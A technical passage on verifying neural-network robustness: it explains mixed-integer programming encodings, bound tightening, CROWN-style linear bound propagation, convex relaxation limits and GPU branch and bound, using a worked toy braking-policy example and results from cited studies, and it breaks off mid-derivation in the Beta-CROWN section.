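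Tjeng and colleagues tested their full method on a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, where it took 3.5 seconds per image on average. When they replaced the lower and upper bounds on each ReLU's input, l and u, with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, the average rose to 4,598 seconds and the solver timed out on 3% of the images. Most of the 4,598 seconds went into computing bounds for the neurons. Three of the four earlier integer-programming verifiers they discuss used symmetric bounds of this kind. When they instead computed the bounds over all possible images rather than the perturbation set, the average was 58 seconds per image, not counting an hour spent once on the reusable bounds.

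### Tightening bounds in stages

Tight bounds take time to compute, so MIPVerify starts with a cheap method and moves to a slower one only where that could help. The margin of the braking policy can illustrate the stages, if one imagines it feeding into another ReLU:

- **Intervals.** Each layer's bounds follow from those of the previous layer alone. Since h1 and h2 both lie between 0 and 1.5, the margin is at least 0 − 1.5 + 1.2 = −0.3. This ignores the fact that h1 and h2 depend on the same inputs.
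- **Linear programs.** The relaxed problem keeps track of that dependence and gives −0.05.
- **Integer programs.** The exact problem gives 0.2, which shows that the next ReLU would always be active.

The verifier stops tightening a neuron's bounds once the lower bound reaches 0 or the upper bound falls to 0, because the neuron is then stable and tighter bounds would not change its encoding. It uses only interval arithmetic in the first layer, where the bounds are exact because the inputs vary independently. The solver can also stop an integer program early and still return a valid bound, though it may be loose.

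Tjeng and colleagues went no further than linear programs in their experiments. Starting with intervals instead of linear programs cut the average time per image from 7.8 to 3.5 seconds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes MIPVerify as using all three stages.

Whether the last stage is worth its computing time depends on how often the bounds get used. In *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, Sosnin and Tsay (2024) tested this on 100 small controllers with six layers of ten neurons. For each one, they allowed an hour to compute how far the controlled system could move in a given direction within four time steps.

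| Source of the bounds | Average time to compute them | Average time to solve the problem | Solved, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.03 s | 996 s | 76 |
| Linear programs | 9.4 s | 423 s | 86 |
| Integer programs | 1,126 s | 5.7 s | 100 |

The solving times cover only the problems that every method solved. For a single question, computing the exact bounds took more time than it saved. But the same bounds can be reused for every direction, so they save time overall when the goal is to outline the whole set of states the system can reach.

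Tighter bounds helped less in a second task, finding the largest possible difference between a network's output and that of the controller it imitates. The average solving time fell only from 1,238 to 885 seconds. Sosnin and Tsay attribute this to the encoding of the original controller, which dominated the problem and did not benefit from better bounds on the network.

### Two ways to ask the question

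A verifier can check whether the perturbation set contains a counterexample, as Reluplex does. The constraints then include margin ≤ 0, and the solver can stop once it finds a feasible point or proves that none exists, without computing the exact minimum margin.

A mixed-integer program can also find the smallest distortion that changes the policy's choice. The distance e from the nominal state becomes a variable, and the solver minimises it subject to −e ≤ xᵢ − sᵢ ≤ e for every coordinate and margin ≤ 0. The inputs still need outer limits, because without them the neurons would have no bounds l and u. Tjeng and colleagues use the range of valid pixel values as these limits.

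For the braking policy, the smallest distortion that makes the two actions tie is 1.2. The tie occurs at (1.2, −1.2), where h1 is 0.6 and h2 is 1.8. Every ε below 1.2 is therefore safe, whereas a proof for ε = 1 would only cover distortions up to 1.

Other distance measures also work. The sum of the absolute changes can be written as a linear objective, while Euclidean distance makes the objective quadratic, so the solver must support quadratic objectives.

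### The MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments

Tjeng and colleagues applied the yes-or-no form to two standard sets of test images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They allowed each pixel to change by up to ε on a scale from 0 to 1 and limited the solver to 20 minutes per image. Most of the networks were trained with methods meant to make them robust. In the table, "attacks" means training on distorted images found by PGD, while "linear bounds" and "semidefinite bounds" mean training to reduce a computed upper limit on the worst-case error.

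| Network and training | ReLUs | ε | Unstable ReLUs (mean) | Counterexample found | Undecided | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, linear bounds | 4,804 | 0.1 | 121 | 4.38% | 0% | 3.5 |
| Same design, trained for larger ε | 4,804 | 0.4 | 173 | 48.98% | 0% | 5.1 |
| Same design, attacks | 4,804 | 0.1 | 546 | 4.21% | 3.00% | 135.7 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, linear bounds | 48,064 | 0.1 | 312 | 2.73% | 0.01% | 46.3 |
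| MNIST, two layers of 200, attacks | 400 | 0.1 | 55 | 9.74% | 0% | 3.7 |
| MNIST, one layer of 500, semidefinite bounds | 500 | 0.1 | 298 | 14.36% | 16.45% | 312.4 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, linear bounds | 6,244 | 2/255 | 371 | 49.84% | 0.36% | 22.4 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, linear bounds | 107,496 | 8/255 | 1,906 | 77.29% | 0.31% | 15.2 |

The counterexample column includes images that the network misclassifies without any distortion. The verifier proved robustness for all other images except the undecided ones.

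The total number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of running time. The network that was slowest to check had only 500, while one with 48,064 was nearly seven times as fast. The number of unstable neurons is a better predictor, as results for the two small convolutional networks tested at ε = 0.1 show. Running time also depends on how many rival classes remain after bounding. Bounds alone eliminated about seven of the ten classes for the residual network, but none for the network with one layer of 500 ReLUs.

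The residual network was far larger than any that a complete verifier had handled before. It also misclassified 73% of the undistorted test images. Its result shows that integer programming could cope with over 100,000 ReLUs when nearly all of them were stable, but not that it could cope with every network of that size.

Small changes to a network can make it easier to verify. In the network with one hidden layer of 500 units, setting the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's to zero reduced the share of timeouts from 16.45% to 3.23%. The ordinary test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

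MIPVerify found the smallest adversarial distortion 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex on small MNIST networks. Tjeng and colleagues took the Reluplex times from an earlier paper instead of running Reluplex themselves, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but differences in hardware are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The exact answers also showed that the best radius guaranteed by the incomplete verifiers of the time was less than half the true one.

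These speeds depended on Gurobi, a commercial solver. On the first network in the table, it decided every image, averaging 3.5 seconds per image. The open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK averaged 18.9 and 35.8 seconds, and GLPK timed out on almost 4% of the images.

### Tuning the solver automatically

Gurobi has many settings, such as how the simplex method chooses its next variable, and verifiers usually leave them at their defaults. *Automated Machine Learning for Neural Network Verification* (König, 2025) tunes 62 of them automatically with a program called SMAC. SMAC runs the solver on sample problems, fits a statistical model that predicts running time from the settings, and uses the model to choose which settings to try next.

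No single configuration worked well on every query. A configuration could be 500 times as fast as the default on one query and time out on another that the default solved. König therefore used a second program, Hydra, to build a set of up to four configurations. Hydra values a new configuration only for the queries on which it beats those already in the set. The verifier runs the set in parallel and stops when one configuration finishes.

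König tested this on MIPVerify and on Venus, another verifier that uses Gurobi. The default and the tuned set had the same total processor time budget. The average times below count each timeout as ten times the time limit and exclude queries that no version solved.

| Verifier and network | Timeouts, default | Timeouts, tuned | Average CPU seconds, default | Average CPU seconds, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
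| MIPVerify, MNIST, one layer of 500 | 17.66% | 14.96% | 20,117 | 8,478 |
| Venus, same network | 9.76% | 6.10% | 6,534 | 636 |
| MIPVerify, an easier MNIST network | 1.57% | 1.38% | 2,969 | 1,844 |
| Venus, same easier network | 1.63% | 0.58% | 1,975 | 272 |
| Venus, ACAS Xu | 1.75% | 1.17% | 1,314 | 443 |

The averages include a penalty for timeouts, so they partly reflect how many queries each version solved. On ACAS Xu, for example, the tuned set solved one more query than the default. Tuning took 192 hours per benchmark, plus validation time, so it makes sense only for someone with many similar queries to run.

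MIPVerify is missing from the ACAS Xu row because it reached its limit of 38,400 CPU seconds on more than 80% of those queries. SMAC learns from differences in running time, so it learns nothing when every configuration times out. Tuning can therefore speed up a verifier on problems it can already nearly solve, but it does not make much larger problems solvable.

### Where integer programming is used today

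The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that the top tools in recent competitions combine bound propagation with branch and bound. These tools no longer give the whole problem to an integer solver, partly because integer-programming methods make little use of graphics processors. Li and colleagues make this point and add that such methods suit relatively shallow networks with piecewise-linear activations.

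Mixed-integer programming is still used on small networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the methods of the winner, α,β-CROWN. For smaller networks, that tool computes tight bounds for the neurons by linear bound propagation and then passes the mixed-integer program to a solver.

Mixed-integer programming can be impractical even for a network of 500 neurons, depending on how many of them are unstable. Liao and colleagues tested a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons and no special training for verification, at ε = 0.026. Attacks showed that at most 90% of the images could be robust. A full integer program proved 40% of them robust, taking an average of 6,100 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN proved the same share in about 1,000 seconds, and raising its time limit from 10 to 2,000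 seconds had increased its share by only 7 percentage points.

Liao and colleagues got better results by giving binary variables to only a few neurons and leaving the rest relaxed. They chose these neurons by solving the relaxed problem once and estimating how much each neuron's error contributes to the bound. In the braking policy, the relaxed solution at (0.5, −1) is correct for neuron 1's output but overstates neuron 2's by 0.25. Making only a2 binary raises the bound by the same 0.25, from −0.05 to 0.2.

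Their verifier first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 to 30 seconds. For images that remain undecided, it then goes through the network layer by layer, solving small integer programs to bound each neuron. On the five-layer classifier, this cut the share of undecided images from 50% to 13%, in an average of 46 seconds. On a CIFAR-10 network with 16,634 ReLUs, the share fell from 20% to 11%, in about 7 minutes. An existing variant of α,β-CROWN that uses integer programs to refine early bounds also reached 13% on the five-layer classifier, but it could not scale to the CIFAR-10 network.

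Better encodings can also help. The four inequalities are the tightest description of a ReLU if z is treated as a single number, but z is a weighted sum, and further constraints on its terms can tighten the relaxation. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2019) gives an ideal formulation that still needs only one binary variable per neuron but requires exponentially many inequalities.

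*SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) instead reduces the number of binary variables. In the braking policy, the solver minimises h1 − h2 + 1.2, so it makes h1 as small as possible. The constraints h1 ≥ 0 and h1 ≥ z1 are then enough to give h1 its correct value, and the binary variable a1 is unnecessary. Neuron 2 still needs its binary variable because the solver makes h2 as large as possible. When a verifier computes both the minimum and the maximum of an output, each neuron in the last hidden layer needs a binary variable in only one of the two problems, which halves the total for that layer.

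Xu and colleagues prove that earlier layers allow no such saving if P ≠ NP. Their verifier works around this limit by treating each layer in turn as the last one when it computes bounds. The resulting tighter bounds make more neurons stable in later layers. In their tests it took up to 58% less time than MIPVerify and up to 67% less than β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound method within α,β-CROWN.

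## Bounding the outputs layer by layer

Integer solvers run much faster with tight lower and upper bounds on every neuron. Bound propagation computes such bounds without calling a solver. Propagating the bounds through to the output also gives a lower bound on the margin. This lower bound is always valid but may be too loose to prove a true property.

### What intervals forget

The simplest version, interval bound propagation, keeps a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. To find the smallest possible value of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the lower bound of its input and each negative weight by the upper bound. To find the largest, it swaps the two bounds. A ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as evaluating the network twice.

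For the braking policy, interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of −0.3 on the margin because it treats h1 and h2 as independent. The margin would equal −0.3 only if h1 were 0 and h2 were 1.5 at the same state, but h2 reaches 1.5 only at (1, −1), where h1 is 0.5.

The appendix of Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, contains an example with a larger error. One neuron in the second layer receives

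2·ReLU(2x1 + x2) + ReLU(4x2 − 3x1),

with x1 between −2 and 2 and x2 between −1 and 3. Intervals allow the first ReLU to reach 7 and the second to reach 18, for a total of 32. But the first needs x1 = 2 and the second needs x1 = −2. The true maximum is 20, and the linear bounds described next give about 24. In a deep network these errors accumulate, since each layer starts from the loosened bounds of the layer before.

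### Two lines for each ReLU

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, bounds each neuron by linear functions instead of fixed numbers. For an unstable neuron, whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, it uses

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle that an integer solver uses in its relaxation. The triangle has two lower edges, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, but CROWN keeps only one lower line so that it can substitute that line into other formulas. The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1. Stable neurons need no approximation.

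Zhang and colleagues choose the slope that leaves the smallest area between the lower line and the ReLU. This area is

(αl² + (1 − α)u²)/2,

so the best slope is 1 if u is larger than |l| and 0 if it is smaller. The verifier makes this choice for each neuron separately.

### Substituting backwards

CROWN starts at the output and works back to the input. Suppose that it already has a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the outputs h of some layer:

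margin ≥ A·h + d

Here A has one coefficient for each neuron and d is a constant. At the last hidden layer the two sides are equal, because the margin is a weighted sum of that layer's outputs. Let the layer's inputs be z = Wh′ + b, where h′ stands for the outputs of the previous layer. CROWN then rewrites the bound in terms of h′:

1. For each neuron i, it takes the lower line if Aᵢ is positive or zero and the upper line if Aᵢ is negative. Call the slope of that line pᵢ and its constant term qᵢ.
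2. It replaces hᵢ with pᵢzᵢ + qᵢ.
3. It replaces z with Wh′ + b and collects terms.

The new coefficients and constant are

A′ = (A ∘ p)W

d′ = d + A·q + (A ∘ p)·b

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The rule in the first step keeps the bound valid. A positive coefficient times something too small gives a result that is too small, and so does a negative coefficient times something too large. For an upper bound on the output, CROWN makes the opposite choices.

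After the first layer, the bound is a linear function of the observation, A·x + d. Its minimum over the box of radius ε around the state s is

A·s + d − ε(|A₁| + |A₂| + … + |Aₙ|).

The formula needs no optimiser and can be adapted to other distance measures. For instance, if ε limits the Euclidean distance, the Euclidean length of A replaces the sum.

In the braking policy, the margin is h1 − h2 + 1.2, so neuron 1 has coefficient 1 and neuron 2 has coefficient −1. CROWN uses the lower line αz1 for neuron 1 and the upper line (z2 + 1.5)/2 for neuron 2:

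margin ≥ αz1 − z2/2 − 0.75 + 1.2 = (α − 0.5)x1 + (0.5α + 0.25)x2 + 0.45

The result depends on the slope α:

| Slope α | Lower bound on the margin | Minimum over the square | Proves every ε below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5x1 + 0.25x2 + 0.45 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5x1 + 0.75x2 + 0.45 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5x2 + 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.96 |

The exact minimum is 0.2 and the policy brakes for every ε below 1.2, so the property holds at ε = 1, but none of the three slopes proves it. Slope 0 does no better than intervals here, and slope 1 does worse because its lower line falls to −1.5 at the left end, where the ReLU outputs 0. Bounds with slope 0 are provably at least as tight as interval bounds, as Xu and colleagues note, but slope 1 has no such guarantee.

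The area rule can't decide between the slopes here, because u and |l| are both 1.5 and every slope leaves the same area. Zhang and colleagues break ties by choosing slope 1, which is the worst of the three. The rule is applied to each neuron separately, but the best slope depends on how that neuron's error combines with the others in the margin. Later verifiers such as α,β-CROWN therefore optimise the slopes.

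The bound is tighter when the calculation starts from the margin instead of the two scores. With slope 1, calculating the scores separately puts "brake" at −0.3 or more and "continue" at 1.5 or less, so the margin could be as low as −1.8. Starting from the margin gives a lower bound of −0.8, because some of the x1 terms cancel before the minimisation.

### Bounds on the hidden neurons

The two lines for a neuron depend on l and u, so CROWN needs bounds on the hidden neurons before it can bound the output. It computes them by the same procedure, treating each hidden neuron in turn as the output. It starts with the first layer, where interval bounds are already exact, and uses the bounds on earlier layers to compute those on the next.

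Bounding the neurons takes up most of the running time. In a network with m layers of n neurons each, bounding all the neurons of layer k takes about k multiplications of n-by-n matrices, each taking about n³ operations. Over all layers, the number of operations grows as m²n³. Doubling the width therefore makes the calculation about eight times as long, and doubling the depth makes it about four times as long, but the running time doesn't grow exponentially as it does with the exact methods.

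CROWN finds a certified radius by binary search. It cannot solve for ε directly because l, u and all the lines change with ε. For each trial ε, it recomputes the bounds starting from the first layer, then raises ε if the margin's lower bound is positive and lowers it otherwise.

### Tanh and sigmoid

The same substitution works for any activation function that lies between two lines. The tanh and sigmoid functions are S-shaped: they curve upwards for negative inputs and flatten out for positive ones. CROWN distinguishes three cases:

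- **All inputs positive.** The curve is concave, so the chord between its two end points lies below it and any tangent lies above it.
- **All inputs negative.** The curve is convex, so the chord lies above it and any tangent lies below it.
- **Inputs on both sides of zero.** The upper line starts at the left end point and touches the curve at some point to the right of zero. The lower line starts at the right end point and touches the curve to the left of zero.

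In the third case the point of contact has no simple formula, so CROWN finds it by binary search. For tanh between −1.5 and 1.5, the upper line touches the curve at about 0.63 and has a slope of about 0.69. If the point of contact would lie beyond the end of the interval, CROWN uses the chord, which is then a valid line.

Bounding networks with these activations took only about 20% longer than bounding ReLU networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The method can also use parabolas instead of straight lines. Parabolas can follow some activations more closely, but the last step then requires solving a quadratic optimisation problem instead of evaluating a formula.

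### CROWN's certified radii

Zhang and colleagues tested CROWN on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, using one processor core. For each image, they picked a rival class at random and computed a radius within which that rival cannot overtake the predicted class. They compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. They also compared it with attacks. A successful attack shows that the true radius is no larger than the distortion it used.

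The table gives averages over 100 images, minus those that the network misclassified, when each pixel can change by up to ε.

| Network | Fast-Lin radius | CROWN radius | Smallest successful attack | CROWN time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.0335 | 0.129 | 0.17 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.0100 | 0.130 | 3.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0017 | 0.0021 | 0.024 | 37 s |
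| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0013 | 0.0017 | 0.022 | 17 s |

CROWN's radius was 9% larger than Fast-Lin's on the two-layer network and 26% larger on the seven-layer one. Deeper networks have more neurons that benefit from a better lower line. CROWN took about twice as long as Fast-Lin on the larger networks.

However, the gap between CROWN's radius and the smallest successful attack also grew with depth. The attack's distortion was about four times CROWN's radius on the two-layer MNIST network and 13 times on the four-layer one. On each network, the true radius lies somewhere between CROWN's radius and the attack's distortion, which may not be the smallest that would succeed. But that distortion was nearly the same on both networks, so looser bounds probably explain most of the drop in CROWN's radius.

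### From layers to computation graphs

Zhang and colleagues derived their formulas for networks in which each layer feeds only the next. Researchers who wanted to apply the method to another architecture had to derive and program new formulas by hand. Xu and colleagues automated this with auto_LiRPA, a library named for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis.

The library represents a network as a computation graph. Each node is one operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, and each edge carries the result of one operation to another. The library only needs a rule for each type of operation that turns a linear bound on its output into a linear bound on its inputs. Li and colleagues give such a rule for products, which often appear when a property includes the physics of the controlled system. If p ≥ l_p and q ≥ l_q, then (p − l_p)(q − l_q) cannot be negative, and multiplying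 this out gives

pq ≥ l_q·p + l_p·q − l_p·l_q.

The right-hand side is linear in p and q, so CROWN can substitute it like the line for a ReLU.

A node may feed several later nodes, as in a residual network, where a layer's output can also bypass the next few layers. The node's coefficient in the bound is then the sum of the contributions from those later nodes, so auto_LiRPA counts how many of them have not yet passed back their contributions and processes the node only when this count reaches zero. This resembles how machine-learning software computes gradients, with linear bounds in place of derivatives.

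The library can also work forwards, writing every neuron's bounds as linear functions of the input. The methods differ mainly in how much computation they need. The table estimates this as a number of ordinary evaluations of the network, up to a constant factor, and calculates that number for an ACAS Xu network with 5 inputs, 300 hidden neurons and 5 outputs.

| Method | Cost grows with | ACAS Xu |
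|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | Nothing further | 1 |
| Linear bounds passed forwards | Number of inputs that can change | 5 |
| Intervals for hidden neurons, then backwards from the output | Number of outputs | 5 |
| Backwards from every neuron, as in CROWN | Number of hidden neurons and outputs | 305 |

For image classifiers, which have thousands of inputs and few outputs, the third method is usually the fastest way to get linear bounds. Many policies have only a handful of inputs, so the forward method is also fast for them. Going backwards from every neuron is slower, but Li and colleagues describe it as giving the tightest bounds on the hidden neurons.

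Xu and colleagues found that linear bounds could prove far more than intervals on a Transformer that judges whether a film review is positive. The perturbation set contained every version of a sentence with a limited number of words replaced by synonyms. The network classified 82.0% of the unchanged sentences correctly. With one replacement allowed, intervals proved that 0.6% of the sentences would keep their correct label, forward bounds proved this for 60.6%, and forward bounds followed by a backward pass proved it for 65.0%. With six replacements allowed, the figures were 0.6%, 35.0% and 38.7%. On a recurrent network with standard training, none of the methods proved this for more than 1% of the sentences.

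The advantage nearly disappears when people train the network to be easy to verify. The bounds are differentiable, so training can adjust the weights to tighten them. After training for one replacement, intervals proved 76.9% of sentences on one Transformer, and intervals followed by a backward pass proved 77.1% on another. Accuracy on unchanged sentences fell to about 79%.

### The limit on relaxing neurons one at a time

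Several research groups developed similar methods independently. The verifiers AI² and DeepZ represent the possible values of a layer by a zonotope, which is the set of points reached from a centre by adding fixed vectors, each scaled by a number between −1 and 1. DeepZ in effect bounds each ReLU by two parallel lines, as Fast-Lin does. DeepPoly, like CROWN, lets the two slopes differ, which usually but not always gives tighter bounds. In the braking policy, parallel lines of slope 0.5 give a bound of −0.05, while lower lines of slope 0 or 1 give a looser one.

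Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that all these methods approximate the same linear program. This program replaces each unstable ReLU with its full triangle, including both lower edges. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the neuron's true behaviour between l and u, so no method that relaxes each ReLU using only its own input z and the bounds l and u can give a higher bound than this program. The same limit applies to a family of methods that solve the dual problem by searching for the best multipliers on the constraints instead of values for the neurons.

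For the braking policy at ε = 1, the limit is −0.05. No choice of slopes can therefore prove the property without further information.

To find out how much the limit matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the linear program exactly. This included solving two smaller linear programs for every hidden neuron to get the tightest l and u. Their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years in total on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. "Fast method" is an algorithm by Wong and Kolter in the same family as CROWN.

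| Training | ε | Attack succeeds | Not proved, integer programming | Not proved, best linear program | Not proved, fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To tighten linear bounds | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| To tighten linear bounds | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

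On the network trained on attacked images, the fast method left 71.34% of the images without a proof. Solving the linear program exactly lowered this only to 61.59%, although attacks succeeded on 15.86%. Integer programming proved many more images robust within its one-hour limit, so much of the gap between these two figures comes from the looseness of the linear program. On the networks trained to tighten linear bounds, integer programming determined whether each image was robust, and the best linear program came within 3 percentage points of the true share of images that were not.

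In a comparison of certified radii on ten images from each dataset, attacks on MNIST networks without special training for verification typically needed 1.5 to 5 times the radius that the linear program could prove safe. For MNIST networks with such training, the ratio was below 1.5.

Salman and colleagues name three sources of looseness. The triangle lets each neuron's input take any value between l and u, regardless of the other neurons in the layer. Loose bounds in early layers loosen the bounds in later ones. Each unstable ReLU also adds its own error, which a verifier can remove by splitting the neuron into its two cases.

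### Relaxing several neurons together

A relaxation can be tighter if it takes more of the network into account at once. The tightest relaxation of a whole network is as hard to compute as the original problem, as *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) points out, so verifiers have to use relaxations of intermediate tightness.

That paper still relaxes one neuron at a time but looks at its individual inputs, not just their weighted sum z, so the limit of the triangle does not apply. In the braking policy, this allows a better upper bound for neuron 2:

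h2 ≤ 0.75x1 + 0.75

Since ReLU(x1 − x2/2) is convex, it is enough to check the four corners of the square. The neuron outputs 1.5 and 0.5 at the corners with x1 = 1, where the bound is 1.5, and it outputs 0 at the other two, where the bound is 0. If neuron 1 gets a lower line with slope 0.75, backward substitution gives

margin ≥ 0.75(x1 + x2/2) − 0.75x1 − 0.75 + 1.2 = 0.375x2 + 0.45,

which is at least 0.075. This proves the property without splitting any neurons.

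Multi-neuron relaxations instead put several neurons of the same layer into one constraint. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) describes them as computing the smallest convex set that contains the joint inputs and outputs of those neurons. In the braking policy, z2 − z1 = −x2 is at most 1. A ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so h2 − h1 is also at most 1. Adding this constraint raises the lower bound on the margin to 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, the exact minimum. The two separate triangles cannot express this constraint because each one involves only h1 or only h2.

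The improvement also appears on larger networks. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) approximated the joint convex sets instead of computing them exactly. Compared with earlier work, its verifier proved robustness for up to 14% more images on ReLU networks, 30% more on sigmoid networks and 34% more on tanh networks.

Joint constraints for every neuron take a lot of computation, so a verifier can save time by using them only where they help most. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) choose a few neurons for joint constraints with rules that verifiers normally use to decide which neuron to split next. These rules pick out neurons whose triangle is too loose, and joint constraints can also reduce that looseness. On MNIST classifiers, Marabou with this method solved 49% more queries than Marabou alone and took 17% less time.

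Joint constraints on a layer give the exact minimum for the braking policy because its margin is a linear function of a single hidden layer. With more layers, they can miss the exact minimum even if they cover every neuron in each layer, as Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. In their example, the first layer has two ReLUs whose outputs can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1). The later layers add up the two outputs' distances from 1. This sum is at least 1 for every pair the first layer can produce. But any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the sum is 0, so the relaxation cannot prove a lower bound above 0.

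Mao and colleagues also proved that the error can be arbitrarily large, and that relaxing any fixed number of consecutive layers together does not remove the problem. A multi-neuron relaxation can still give exact answers if one first rewrites the network with extra ReLUs that leave its output unchanged, or if one divides the input set into convex pieces and bounds the network on each piece separately. Dividing the input set can also make single-neuron relaxations exact, but they may need more pieces.

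## Splitting into cases on a GPU

For the braking policy at ε = 1, CROWN's best slope gives a lower bound of −0.05 on the margin, but the true minimum is 0.2. Branch and bound tightens such bounds by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately, until it has proved every case or found a counterexample.

Suppose the verifier splits neuron 2. If neuron 2 is inactive, the margin is h1 + 1.2, which is at least 1.2. If it is active, h2 equals z2, and the lower line αz1 for neuron 1 gives

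margin ≥ αz1 − z2 + 1.2 = (α − 1)x1 + (0.5α + 0.5)x2 + 1.2.

With α = 1, the right-hand side is x2 + 1.2, which is at least 0.2 over the square. Both cases have positive lower bounds, so the policy brakes everywhere in the square. The proof needed only one split, and neuron 1 stayed relaxed.

Integer solvers also use branch and bound, but they solve a linear program for each case, and linear programming makes little use of graphics processors (GPUs). Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very fast. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore used bound propagation for nearly all cases and solved a linear program only as a last resort.

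### Optimising the slopes

The verifier has to change the slopes as it splits. Before the split, the best slope for neuron 1 was 0.5. If the verifier kept that slope in the case where neuron 2 is active, the bound would still be −0.05.

Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for better slopes without risking a false proof. Xu and colleagues do this by gradient ascent, a method now known as α-CROWN. Each step computes how the bound changes with each slope, adjusts the slopes to raise the bound, and moves any slope outside the range from 0 to 1 back into it. For the unsplit braking policy, the bound is −0.3 + 0.5α up to α = 0.5 and 0.7 − 1.5α beyond it, so gradient ascent settles near 0.5. The verifier can stop after any number of steps, because an imperfect slope gives a looser bound that is still valid.

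If the bounds l and u on the hidden neurons stay fixed, the best slopes give the same result as the linear program. In deeper networks, α-CROWN can do better than the linear program because the slopes in early layers also affect l and u in later layers, and gradient ascent can improve all of these together. A linear program has to treat l and u as constants to stay linear.

### Bounding many cases at once

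Xu and colleagues' verifier keeps a list of unproved cases. In each round it takes up to 400 of them, splits each in two, runs ten steps of gradient ascent on all the new cases together, and discards the ones it has proved.

The team tested it on three CIFAR-10 classifiers with 3,172 to 6,244 ReLUs, called Base, Wide and Deep. Each method had up to an hour per query to determine whether a particular wrong label could score higher than the right one. The table compares versions of the method with BaBSR, an earlier branch-and-bound verifier that solves a linear program for every case. "Easy" queries took BaBSR at most 800 seconds, and "hard" ones took it more than 2,400.

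| Average seconds per query | Base, easy | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 522 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| Batches of cases, slopes not optimised | 587 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| Optimised slopes, one case at a time | 94 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
| Optimised slopes and batches | 12 | 634 | 375 | 82 |

Processing cases in batches did not help on its own, because the bounds were so loose that the verifier made little progress however many cases it processed. Optimised slopes made the verifier 2 to 10 times as fast as BaBSR, and adding batches made it 4.5 to 44 times as fast. The GPU accounted for only part of the speedup, since the full method also beat BaBSR on a single processor core.

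### Why bound propagation alone is not complete

Ordinary bound propagation can give loose bounds even after a verifier has split every unstable neuron. The network is then linear in each case, but the method minimises over the whole input box, including inputs that do not belong to the case.

Suppose the verifier had split both neurons of the braking policy. With neuron 1 inactive and neuron 2 active, the margin is 1.2 − x1 + x2/2. Its minimum over the square is −0.3, at (1, −1). But z1 is 0.5 there, so neuron 1 is active and the point is outside this case. The minimum within the case is 0.2. Bound propagation would still give a lower bound of −0.3, and there would be no neurons left to split.

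Some cases contain no inputs. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, and the property to verify is that the output is never negative. The property holds because the output is always zero. A verifier that splits the two ReLUs separately also considers the case where the first is inactive and the second is active. No input belongs to this case, but the verifier computes the output as −x, which can be as low as −1.

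A linear program avoids both problems because it includes the inequalities that define the case. Xu and colleagues run one when the list reaches 12,000 unproved cases. If it proves a case, the verifier tries the parent case next, since proving the parent removes every case below it.

According to their completeness theorem, the linear program only needs to detect the empty cases. The braking policy is a counterexample. The case above contains (0, −1), so it is not empty, but bound propagation cannot prove it. The mistake does not affect their verifier, which also uses the linear program's bound on the margin.

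### Putting the split into the bound

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, removed the need for a linear program. Suppose that backward substitution has reached the layer that contains a split neuron j, with the bound

margin ≥ A·z + d,

and that the case requires zⱼ ≤ 0. For any β ≥ 0, the product βzⱼ is zero or negative at every input in the case. Adding it to the right-hand side therefore keeps the bound valid:

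margin ≥ A·z + d + βzⱼ.

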